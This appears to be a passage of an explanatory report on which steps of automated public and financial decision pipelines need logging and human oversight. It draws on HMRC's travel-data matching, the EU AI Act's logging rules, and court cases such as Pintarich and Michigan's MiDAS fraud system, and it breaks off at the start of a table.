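# Logging and Human Oversight of Each Consequential Step in Automated Decisions

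## What are the steps of an automated decision, and which ones are consequential?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation reaches wholly or partly with software. Banks use such software for loan applications, employers for sifting candidates, and public bodies for visas, taxes and benefits. Software and staff work through a series of steps, and the whole series, from taking in a case to the decision's effect on a person, is an automated decision pipeline. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws a similar view from English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that starts before the decision and continues into its consequences.

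Splitting the pipeline into steps is useful because one step can fail while the steps around it work properly, and who can spot the failure depends on which step it is.

### A constructed case: the benefits office

The following example is invented. A city benefits office handles 10,000 cases a month. Its software compares each claim with wage data from employers and flags 500 claims as overpaid. Of those flags, 400 are right and 100 are wrong. A caseworker looks at each flag, and if the caseworker confirms it, the payment stops. The office is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on real cases. The company that built the software is the provider.

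One flag in five is therefore wrong, but nobody in the office knows which ones when they appear. If the caseworkers confirmed all 500, a hundred people a month would lose money the office owes them. No one knows how many overpayments are among the 9,500 unflagged claims, because no one examines those claims.

| Step | In the benefits office | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
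| Intake | A clerk enters the claimant's details and reported income | The clerk mistypes a birth date or loses a form | The claimant, if the office sends her a copy |
| Data matching | Software joins the claim to a wage record | It picks the wages of a stranger with the same name | A member of staff who compares the two records |
| Scoring | Software estimates how likely an overpayment is | Old wage data push lawful claims over the cut-off | An analyst who compares scores with later results |
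| Recommendation | The caseworker's screen shows "overpaid, stop payment" | The screen hides how weak the match was | A caseworker who opens the underlying file |
| Binding | The caseworker confirms the flag | The person confirming has no authority to do so | A supervisor who checks who confirmed what |
| Execution | The payment system stops the payment | It stops the wrong payment, or closes the whole claim | Payments staff who compare the order with the bank file |
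| Notice | The office writes to the claimant | The letter goes to an old address or omits the reason | The claimant, when the money fails to arrive |
| Outcome | The claimant lives without the money | A lawful claimant falls behind on rent | The claimant, her landlord, an advice worker |
| Appeal | A second official decides the case again | The official relies on the same faulty match | An official who asks for payslips |

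The claimant is the only person who knows immediately whether the wages are hers, but she doesn't learn of the match until after the payment has stopped. Until then, catching a wrong match depends on staff who have no particular reason to doubt the record.

Something similar happened in the United Kingdom in 2025, when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays Child Benefit, used Home Office records of air travel to look for claimants who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and suspended each claimant's payments as it opened the enquiry. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of the claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. The 59% may overstate the share of bad matches, because HMRC had by then let people confirm their eligibility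 by telephone without documents, which probably made it easier for some ineligible claimants to pass.

The travel data came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who never boarded. The data showed one mother taking a flight she had not checked in for. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reported that she was in hospital with sepsis at the time. Other claimants flew out of Northern Ireland but came home through Ireland and across the land border, so the flight data missed their return.

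HMRC counted compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but it had no direct measure of how claimants fared. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but the National Audit Office reported that telephone calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, and from 4% to 16% as a share of active enquiries. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, and by then it had suspended thousands of payments.

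### Binding, execution and outcome

Binding is when a score, a suspicion or a recommendation becomes a decision that the organisation treats as settled. In the benefits office, this happens when the caseworker confirms the flag, after the score is produced and before the letter is sent. A practical sign of binding is that the next step goes ahead without anyone reconsidering the decision. Execution is carrying out the decision, in this case by stopping the payment. Outcome is what then happens to the person, including whether the decision proves wrong and whether anyone reverses it.

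Each of these can fail alone. Suppose a trainee who has no authority to confirm flags confirms one anyway. The claimant had received too much, so the system stops the right payment and the claimant ends up with exactly what the rules allow. Only the binding failed, and anyone who checks just the payment and the result will miss it. The same trainee may later confirm a wrong flag.

In another case, an authorised caseworker confirms an overpayment, but the payment system loses the instruction and the June payment goes out unchanged. The claimant has read the letter and sends the money back. The decision was valid and she ends up with the correct amount, but the office did not carry out what it had approved.

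The third failure is the hardest on claimants. Suppose an authorised caseworker applies the right rule to the wage record on file, and the payment stops on the approved date. Three weeks later, a payslip shows that the wages belonged to another person with the same name. Binding and execution were both sound, but the claimant has already missed her rent, and restoring the payment on appeal can't undo that.

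A pipeline can also include more than one binding decision. HMRC first decided to suspend a payment and later decided whether to end the claim. If a claimant did not answer the letter within a month, HMRC terminated the payments, so not replying had the effect of a decision. The suspension was formally provisional, but it was the more consequential decision for a family that relied on the money. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending any payments, so the people who knew most about their circumstances could object in time.

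### A test for a consequential step

A step is consequential if its result can change what happens to the person the decision is about, or can determine what later steps will do. Confirming a flag and stopping a payment both meet the first condition. The second condition adds steps that don't affect anyone directly.

Matching two databases meets the test for a consequential step, although it looks clerical and doesn't change any payment itself. The software compares names and birth dates and joins the rows that agree. In the benefits office, the scoring software then takes the joined wages as given, and the caseworker sees an income figure that already includes them. If the matching software has joined the wrong person's wages, a payment can be stopped even when every later step runs as designed.

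American law has treated it that way for decades. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) sets out the duties that a 1988 statute places on federal agencies. Before an agency cuts or stops a benefit because of a data match, it must normally verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding. In 1990 a House committee explained that nobody should lose a benefit merely because a name came up as a "raw hit". *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, announced a four-year waiver of the written agreements that agencies otherwise need for certain matches, but left verification and notice in force. It also counts the investigation that follows a match, and any final action, as part of the matching programme.

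As an exception, the statute lets an agency's data integrity board waive verification when the information covers only identity and benefit amounts and the board has high confidence in it. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), part of its staff manual, lists three agencies whose data qualify, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. For those matches, the system posts the data, generates the notice and adjusts the benefit automatically, unless the data need further work. Matching, binding and execution then happen almost as one step, and the case for allowing this depends entirely on the quality of the incoming data.

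A step can also become more consequential when the steps around it change. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of continuing work in the UK before they opened an enquiry, and this check removed 12% of the matches. Those staff were not available for the 2025 rollout. HMRC judged the check too complicated for temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process. The National Audit Office traced this decision to a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff. As a result, there was far less checking between a match and a suspended payment. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check in the autumn, it automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, about 22% of those it had suspended. The simpler check favoured claimants, so some of those reinstated may have been ineligible, but the number gives an idea of how many suspensions the original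 check might have prevented.

If the test is applied loosely, every step counts as consequential, since each one feeds the next. A result should therefore count as "fixing" a later step only when that step takes the result as given. Software that assigns files to caseworkers by surname fixes very little if every caseworker makes the same examination. The European Commission has defended automated sorting of migration files on roughly this ground, arguing that an official who received an unsuitable file would redirect it.

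Palmiotto (2024) disagrees in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, using as her main example a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applications into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. The Home Office said that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But the risk level determined how closely an officer would examine an application, and applicants of certain nationalities were refused more often and waited longer. That pattern does not prove that the sorting caused the refusals, and the Home Office has never released the full details of the algorithm. Still, the example shows that calling a step "allocation" does not settle whether it is consequential. That depends on whether someone later in the process really reconsiders the earlier result, which has to be established separately for each pipeline.

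### Logs, decision records and audit trails

A log is a time-ordered set of entries about events, written as they happen. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. In a benefits office, a log might show that the matching software returned a wage record at 09:14, that a particular user pressed "confirm" at 14:02, and that the payment run skipped the claimant at midnight. None of these entries gives the reason for stopping the payment.

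The reason belongs in a decision record, which covers one decision and lists the question, the evidence, the rule, the authority, the scope and the way to challenge the decision. For the same claimant, the record would show that the question was whether she was overpaid in May, the evidence was a particular wage record, and the named caseworker had authority only to stop one payment.

An audit trail lets an outsider follow the case from start to finish. NIST's glossary defines *audit trail* as a chronological record good enough to reconstruct the sequence of events from inception to result. An office can have many logs and still have no audit trail. If the matching software and the payment system use different case numbers, nobody can trace a skipped payment back to the wage record behind it, even if each system's own log is carefully kept.

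### Overseeing a system and reviewing a case

People also confuse human review with human oversight. Review means that one person examines one case and has the power to change the result, while oversight means that people monitor the automated system and have the power to intervene in it. The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, also bases its definition of oversight on a human operator's active involvement in monitoring. A seminar definition published by the German science news service idw is broader and includes both stepping in on individual decisions and improving the conditions under which the system works.

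The two activities catch different errors. A caseworker who reviews one file may discover that the wages belong to someone else, but she is unlikely to discover that the software now matches against five years of records instead of one. This happened at HMRC, where the Home Office match covered absences over the previous 12 months in the pilot and over five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned the change and identified it only after the rollout had begun. Monitoring the totals did not help at first either, because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same. Conversely, an overseer in the benefits office could see a steady 500 flags a month and learn nothing about the hundred people flagged wrongly. According to the EDPS (2026) checklist, the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation puts it into practice, and arrangements should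 be more formal and robust where the risk to people is high.

### What "a human makes the final decision" leaves out

Organisations often answer criticism of an automated system by saying that a person takes the final step. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making because staff suspended the payments by hand, following guidance, and weighed the evidence before ending a claim. That may be accurate for those two steps, but it leaves out the matching, which produced the list of people to investigate, and the period over which the software searched.

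In the benefits office, the caseworker controls whether a flag becomes binding. She does not choose which 500 claims reach her, and she never sees the other 9,500. Unless she opens the original records, she does not control which wages count as the claimant's. After she presses "confirm", the payment system determines in practice what stops and when. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may also weaken her control over whether to confirm a flag.

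People take part at different steps in different systems. Under the EU's planned travel authorisation scheme, as Palmiotto describes it, software issues the authorisation when its checks produce no hit, and national officials decide only the applications with a hit. Officials therefore make every refusal but almost none of the approvals. She also discusses a Canadian case in which officials made the final decision to withdraw two sisters' refugee status, but relied mainly on a photo comparison from facial recognition software. A court later found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

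Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists as a myth the belief that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. Verfassungsblog (2025) raises the related question of whether a person's presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Neither question has a general answer for a whole pipeline. For the benefits office, one would have to establish, for each of the nine steps, who can change the result, what that person sees, and whether they can change it before the payment stops or only afterwards.

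## Which steps should be logged, and what should each record contain?

An official may need to find out, months after a payment has stopped, who could have changed the result and what that person saw. The official will depend on records that staff and software made at the time, so the office has to decide in advance what to record and in how much detail. Cobbe and colleagues propose an approach they call reviewability, in which the organisation goes through its decision process step by step and asks who may later demand an account of each step and what information that person would need.

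### Four stages and twelve steps

| Stage | Steps | Examples of what to record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The aim of the system and the case for it, the risks that staff identified, the contract with the supplier |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from, how engineers filled gaps in them, which methods they tried and dropped, the test results |
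| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Manuals and staff training, the inputs and outputs for each case, what the screen showed, the actions that followed |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Why an audit took place and what it found, which records the organisation released, to whom and when |

The benefits office's pipeline begins with a claim, so almost all of it falls within the decision-making stage, though appeals are closer to investigation. The framework adds seven steps before any claim arrives.

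Much research on accountable algorithms tries to explain how a model reaches its output, but Cobbe and colleagues argue that faults often lie elsewhere, such as in the organisation's purpose for using the model or in an assumption its designers made. In English administrative law, a court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, but they must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can apply that rule to a machine-learning system without understanding its calculations, by examining the factors the designers selected, the training data, the inputs for the case and any output that a person relied on. The designers settle the factors and the training data long before the first claim, so a record that starts with the claim will miss both.

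In the HMRC exercise, for example, a log of individual suspensions would show thousands of matches that ran normally. To see that HMRC had moved the payroll check and lengthened the search period, a reviewer would need a document from the commissioning stage that stated the approved search period and the checks staff were meant to make.

Procurement also matters because the supplier often holds the records. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. They recommend that organisations secure the power to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. An office that leaves these powers out of the contract will be in a weak position to ask for them once a dispute begins.

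Model building also involves value judgments that look like technical choices. In an American dispute over software that predicted reoffending, critics pointed out that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to be rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that among defendants with the same score, roughly equal shares of both groups reoffended. In practice, no model could have satisfied both definitions of fairness. Unless developers record which definition they chose and why, nobody can later dispute the choice.

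Once the system is running, the records have to describe what people and software actually do. The benefits office's manual may tell caseworkers to open the wage record before they confirm a flag. The manual is worth keeping, but only a log entry for each file they open can show whether they followed that instruction.

### What makes a record useful

Cobbe and colleagues set four tests for the information in a record. It should be relevant to the people likely to ask for an account, comprehensible to them, and proportionate to the level of detail they need. It should also be accurate, meaning correct, complete and representative.

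In the benefits office, a claimant who disputes a flag needs the match entry, with the employer's name and the month, to see whose wages the office counted as hers. She doesn't need the scoring model's training settings, but an auditor investigating why flags have doubled may. The office may therefore need to present the same event in two ways, as a line of numeric codes that an analyst can search and as a sentence that the claimant can check against her payslips.

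The tests can conflict. A complete record is safer, since gaps can make a fault appear to lie at the wrong step. But recording everything can hide the important entry among thousands of trivial ones, an effect Cobbe and colleagues discuss as the "transparency paradox". They do not prescribe a list of fields, because the right list depends on the system and on who is asking. That is reasonable for a general framework, but an office could follow it faithfully and still lack the entry that a claimant needs.

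### The logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits, hiring and credit. AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I is also high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime.

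The article lists three purposes for the logs, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in operation. These purposes do not include helping affected people contest decisions, although the same entries may be useful for that.

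Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A benefits office would find a similar list useful because its own matching raises the same questions, but the law does not specify which fields its kind of system must record.

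Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them, and to assign competent staff to oversee the system.

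The benefits office could keep every log that Articles 19 and 26 require and still be unable to explain why it stopped a payment. Providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so if the provider runs the scoring software on its own servers, the office may hold no scoring logs. The duty also covers only logs that the AI system generates automatically, which excludes a caseworker's written reason for stopping a payment and entries in a separate payment system.

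None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office were in the EU and had bought its software in 2026, it could lawfully run it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting the Act's logging requirements. Other law, such as data protection law, would still apply.

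### Two unfinished standards

The amendment cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Engineers need these standards to determine which events are "relevant for" the purposes in Article 12.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, June 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had just reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. It also reported that the European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. In September 2026, StandICT.eu's page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft. According to that page, the standard sets out common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events.

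The European draft is the one meant to support compliance with the AI Act. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, it covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to identify which events to log, and which events deployers need for monitoring. It also refers to the international standard. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027 and lists the draft as not harmonised, so following it does not yet create a legal presumption of compliance. If the forecast holds, providers of Annex III systems will have the finished text about six months before their duties begin.

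### Why an event log leaves legal questions open

Even a detailed log may not show whether a decision was legally authorised. Suppose the benefits office's log contains the line "user 17, confirm, 14:02, permitted". User 17 may have had authority to stop payments that afternoon, or her manager may have withdrawn it that morning without anyone updating the software. The log would contain the same line in either case.

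Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this observation into a general criterion. A record E is enough to answer a yes-or-no question D if some procedure f gives the correct answer, f(E), in every case within the question's scope. No such procedure exists if two cases have the same record but different answers. Janssen argues that for questions about specific events, the record must therefore contain a label that assigns the event to the relevant legal category (a "typing") and the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of data came from or whether a permission was valid at that moment.

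In each of his four example findings, he assumes a bare log, which records that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the system permitted it.

| Question | What the bare log lacks | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether the content was protected and whether the channel led outside | Labels for the type of data and the type of channel |
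| Was a human able to intervene? | Whether anyone had the authority and enough time | Who held authority at that point, and how long the chance to intervene lasted |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether what one party sent derived from what another had read | A link from the source to the message, with a label for each side of the barrier |
| Was delegated authority valid when someone used it? | Whether the authority was still in force and covered the action | The grant, its scope, any withdrawal, and the dates of each |

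The information barrier is the clearest of the four. One software agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a company deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the messages, and a list of permitted reads and sends cannot show whether this happened.

The argument is sound but narrow. Its conclusion follows almost directly from Janssen's definition of the bare log as one without labels or relations, and he acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if the records organisations already keep contain both. An investigator can also combine sources. The benefits office's staff register may show when user 17 lost her authority, and if it keeps past entries and uses the same user number, the investigator can answer the question from the two records together. In practice, then, linking records and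 preserving their history matters more than building one elaborate log.

The criterion is also a minimum, since a record with the right labels and relations can still be incomplete or false. It does not cover questions about patterns, such as whether the software flags women more often than men, because answering them requires statistics over many cases.

Janssen has designed an experiment to test the idea. Three expert panels would judge the same cases. The first would get a plain action log, the second would also get the links between events, and the third would get the log, the links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on the relational questions, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. The July 2026 version reports no results, so nobody yet knows how much the additions help people in practice.

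### Two formats compared

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a Decision Event Schema with one structured record per decision. Each record has six groups of fields: the inputs and their sources, the logic the system applied, the other systems involved, quality indicators such as a confidence score, any human override, and timing. Solozobov compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all six groups.

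Ten fields are always required: the schema version, an identifier for the decision, the type of decision, the type of logic (for example rules, a model or a person), the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a cryptographic link to the previous record, and a label for how detailed the record is. A record with only these fields could show that decision 4,182 produced the output "overpaid" on 3 June, but not who was affected, what evidence was used or which rule was applied.

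More detailed records add the missing evidence. For a rule-based decision, they must list the rules the software evaluated, and for a model, they must give details such as its identity, output and confidence. The record still cannot show how a machine-learning model's inputs led to its output. Solozobov accepts this limit and says a meaningful explanation under data protection law would need something beyond his schema. He also describes the AI Act's logs as "tamper-resistant", which is a sensible property, but Article 12 does not use that term.

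The rules on overrides are stricter. If a person changes the software's output, the record must contain the original and changed outputs, the time, the person's identifier and a reason. If nobody overrides the output, the before-and-after fields must be absent. This is a problem for the benefits office, where most flags are correct and a caseworker will usually agree with the software. If the office recorded only the software's recommendation and "no override", it would not have to name the caseworker who made the recommendation binding. It should therefore record the caseworker's confirmation as a separate human decision, for which the schema always requires an identifier and a reason.

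Financial markets record responsibility more directly. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580, as adopted in June 2016, a trading venue's record of an order has separate fields for the client, the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision within the member firm, and the person or algorithm responsible for its execution. The parent regulation requires venues to keep order data for at least five years. The EU amended that regulation in 2024, so the field list now in force may differ.

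The two formats have nearly opposite strengths. The order record identifies who decided, who executed and for which client, but it has no field for the reason. The Decision Event Schema has room for inputs, rules, confidence and reasons, but no required field for the affected person and no dedicated field for whoever carried out the decision, though it has an optional list of the systems expected to use the output. A benefits office needs both sets of fields, because a caseworker may correctly confirm an overpayment and a payments clerk may then stop payments to the wrong account.

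### A minimum record for the benefits office

The table below applies these ideas to the invented office, assuming that claimants have twelve months to appeal. "Appeal period" means those twelve months, or longer if an appeal is still open. The periods in the table are suggestions, and a real office would have to check them against its own data protection and archive rules. Every entry about a claim also carries the same case number, so staff can follow the claim from one system to the next.

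| Step | Minimum fields | Who writes them | How long to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, approved search period and cut-off, required checks, who approved them, later changes | The manager responsible for the system | While the system is in use, plus the appeal period |
| Intake | Details as the claimant gave them, time, clerk, corrections | The clerk and the intake software | Appeal period |
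| Data matching | Identifiers of both records, which details agreed and which did not, date of the wage data, software version | The matching software | Appeal period |
| Scoring | Inputs, score, cut-off, model version | The scoring software | Appeal period for flagged claims and a random sample of the rest, six months for the others |
| Recommendation | What the screen showed, including the strength of the match | The case-management software | Appeal period |
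| Binding | Question, evidence, rule, caseworker, authority on that date, reason | The caseworker, with authority taken from the staff register | Appeal period |
| Execution | Decision identifier, payment affected, amount, date, person or system responsible, result | The payment system, with the bank's file as a separate check | Appeal period |
| Notice | Text of the letter, address, date sent, whether it came back | The mailing software | Appeal period |
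| Outcome | Money withheld or restored, dates, hardship that the claimant reports | The caseworker, partly from what the claimant says | Appeal period |
| Appeal | New evidence, official, result, reason, step at which any error arose | The appeal official | Appeal period, then statistics without names |

Six months would be too short for most of these entries. A claimant could still appeal in the tenth month, but the office would no longer have the record of the match that led to her losing the payment. The AI Act's six months are a minimum, and the Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which arguably already means a longer period here.

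The scoring row has a sample of unflagged claims so that an analyst can later estimate how many overpayments the software missed.

The outcome row is probably the hardest to fill, since most of what happens to a claimant happens outside the office's systems. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In 41% of responses, the organisation recorded information about users of the system, but only 9% mentioned other people affected by its results. Some users are presumably also the subjects of decisions, so the real gap may be smaller.

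### Volume, privacy and the people who write the records

Storage is a common objection to detailed records, and it is a stronger one for systems that make more decisions. Solozobov estimates that his lightest record takes 200 to 500 bytes and a full one takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. At 20 kilobytes each, full records of all 10,000 monthly cases in the benefits office would take up about 200 megabytes. A fraud filter that makes 1,000 decisions a second would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day at the same record size. Solozobov calculated these sizes rather than measuring them, but they would have to be far too low for storage to become a problem for the office.

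For fast systems, Solozobov suggests brief records for routine decisions and full ones for high-stakes or unusual cases. But the system may misjudge which cases are unusual. If it confidently matches someone to another person's wages, the case looks routine and could get the least detailed record. For every decision by a system classed as high-risk under the AI Act, he recommends at least the middle level of detail, including the inputs.

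Privacy is a more serious problem. The full record of a benefits claim combines income, address, family circumstances and perhaps illness, and it becomes a new target for theft or misuse. The office can instead store a hash, a short code computed from the data. An auditor can then check that a document is the one the software used, but cannot read its contents from the hash, so if the office has deleted the document, the auditor cannot tell whose wages it contained. Hashing also protects simple facts poorly, since anyone can compute the hash of every possible birth date and look for a match.

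Deleting data early also has drawbacks. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force's face recognition system, which deleted images of people it did not recognise in order to protect their privacy. This made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly. The benefits office would face the same problem if it deleted unflagged claims early. Keeping a small random sample of them under strict access rules seems a fair compromise.

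Records also affect the staff who write them. To make work recordable, an organisation breaks it into units that a computer can track, and employees then adjust their behaviour to the tracking. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture". In "coffee badging", for example, employees who must attend in person tap their card at the door and leave soon afterwards, so the count of badge taps is accurate but no longer measures attendance. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

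Of the 100 practitioners, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. One said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 47% said their organisations also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". Twenty-three reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

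The most worrying account came from one respondent, who had seen people "performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and then reversing the changes after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also list falsification among the things staff may do, but they did not count how often it happened. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages can't be applied to employers in general. Still, one such episode is enough to show that an auditor who sees only the current state of a database can be misled.

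An office can make this harder by never overwriting an entry. In Solozobov's schema, later information goes into a new record that refers to the original, so a change before an audit and a reversal after it would both remain visible. Tamper-evident logs also reveal whether anyone has altered an old entry. Neither method helps if the entry was untrue when the caseworker wrote it. If the benefits office judged its caseworkers by the number of flags they closed each day, some would probably learn to type "wages checked" without opening the file, and the log would show checks that never took place.

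## What evidence shows that a decision was properly made binding?

A log entry showing that a caseworker confirmed a flag doesn't prove that the organisation made its decision at that step, or that the caseworker had grounds for the decision. Organisations can also be wrong about the step at which they make a decision, and some have an interest in naming a different one. Courts in Europe, Australia and the United States have had to work out where the decision was made from evidence of what staff and software actually did.

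### A credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders forecasts of whether a person will repay. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

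The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score. The CJEU therefore held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection rule that restricts solely automated decisions. Otherwise, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, or get one from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

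Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. The best evidence of that use is a series of cases showing the score, the lender's answer and anything else that changed the answer. Agreement alone proves little, since a careful lender would often agree with an accurate score. But in the benefits office, 100 of the 500 monthly flags are wrong. If caseworkers confirmed 498 of the 500, at least 98 wrong flags would become binding, and the office could hardly argue that its caseworkers made the decisions.

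### A letter with no decision behind it

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the debt with both men and then typed details into a template. The computer produced a letter that offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this sum as "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed interest, and in 2016 it waived only a small part.

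In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but two of them held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act that makes it final. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had not read the letter before it went out, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. Three days before the letter, he had noted that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider the remission" of interest.

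Justice Kerr dissented. An authorised officer had handled the request in the ordinary way and had sent something that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr thought a public body should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He added that government computers already make decisions without any human thought. The majority replied that a mismatch like this was unlikely to arise often, which Kerr doubted. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

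Kerr has the better argument about automated letters, since the person who receives one can't know what the officer was thinking. But the majority did not lay down a rule for every automated decision, and they accepted that their description of a decision might not fit all issues. They did not rule on whether the letter bound the Tax Office as a contract, because Pintarich's lawyers raised that argument too late. An office that sends template letters can avoid much of the problem by linking each letter to a numbered decision record, so that the software can't print a letter without one.

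### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further by letting software both reach the conclusion and perform the outward act. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes in detail how the system worked.

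MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave only a total, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The formula would show her earning $500 every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing, so her honest claim would look false.

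MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. One of the listed answers was "I needed the money". Anyone who chose it received a fraud finding, even after denying intending to mislead. So did anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so questionnaires also went to people who no longer received benefits. Online users got a general email that did not mention fraud, and the agency kept mailing letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned.

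Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS had no way to establish intent. It still issued a notice stating that "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", without giving a reason. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment, and the agency could then take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

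One claimant's notice listed her wages as $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. Identical weekly amounts suggest that the figure was an average, which can't show which weeks she worked. The agency demanded $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't show that the agency's finding was wrong.

### How many findings were wrong

The error rate most often quoted for Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system is 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from a first, partial review. That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, presents 93% as the system's error rate between 2013 and 2015, but the final review produced a lower figure. The totals are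 in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
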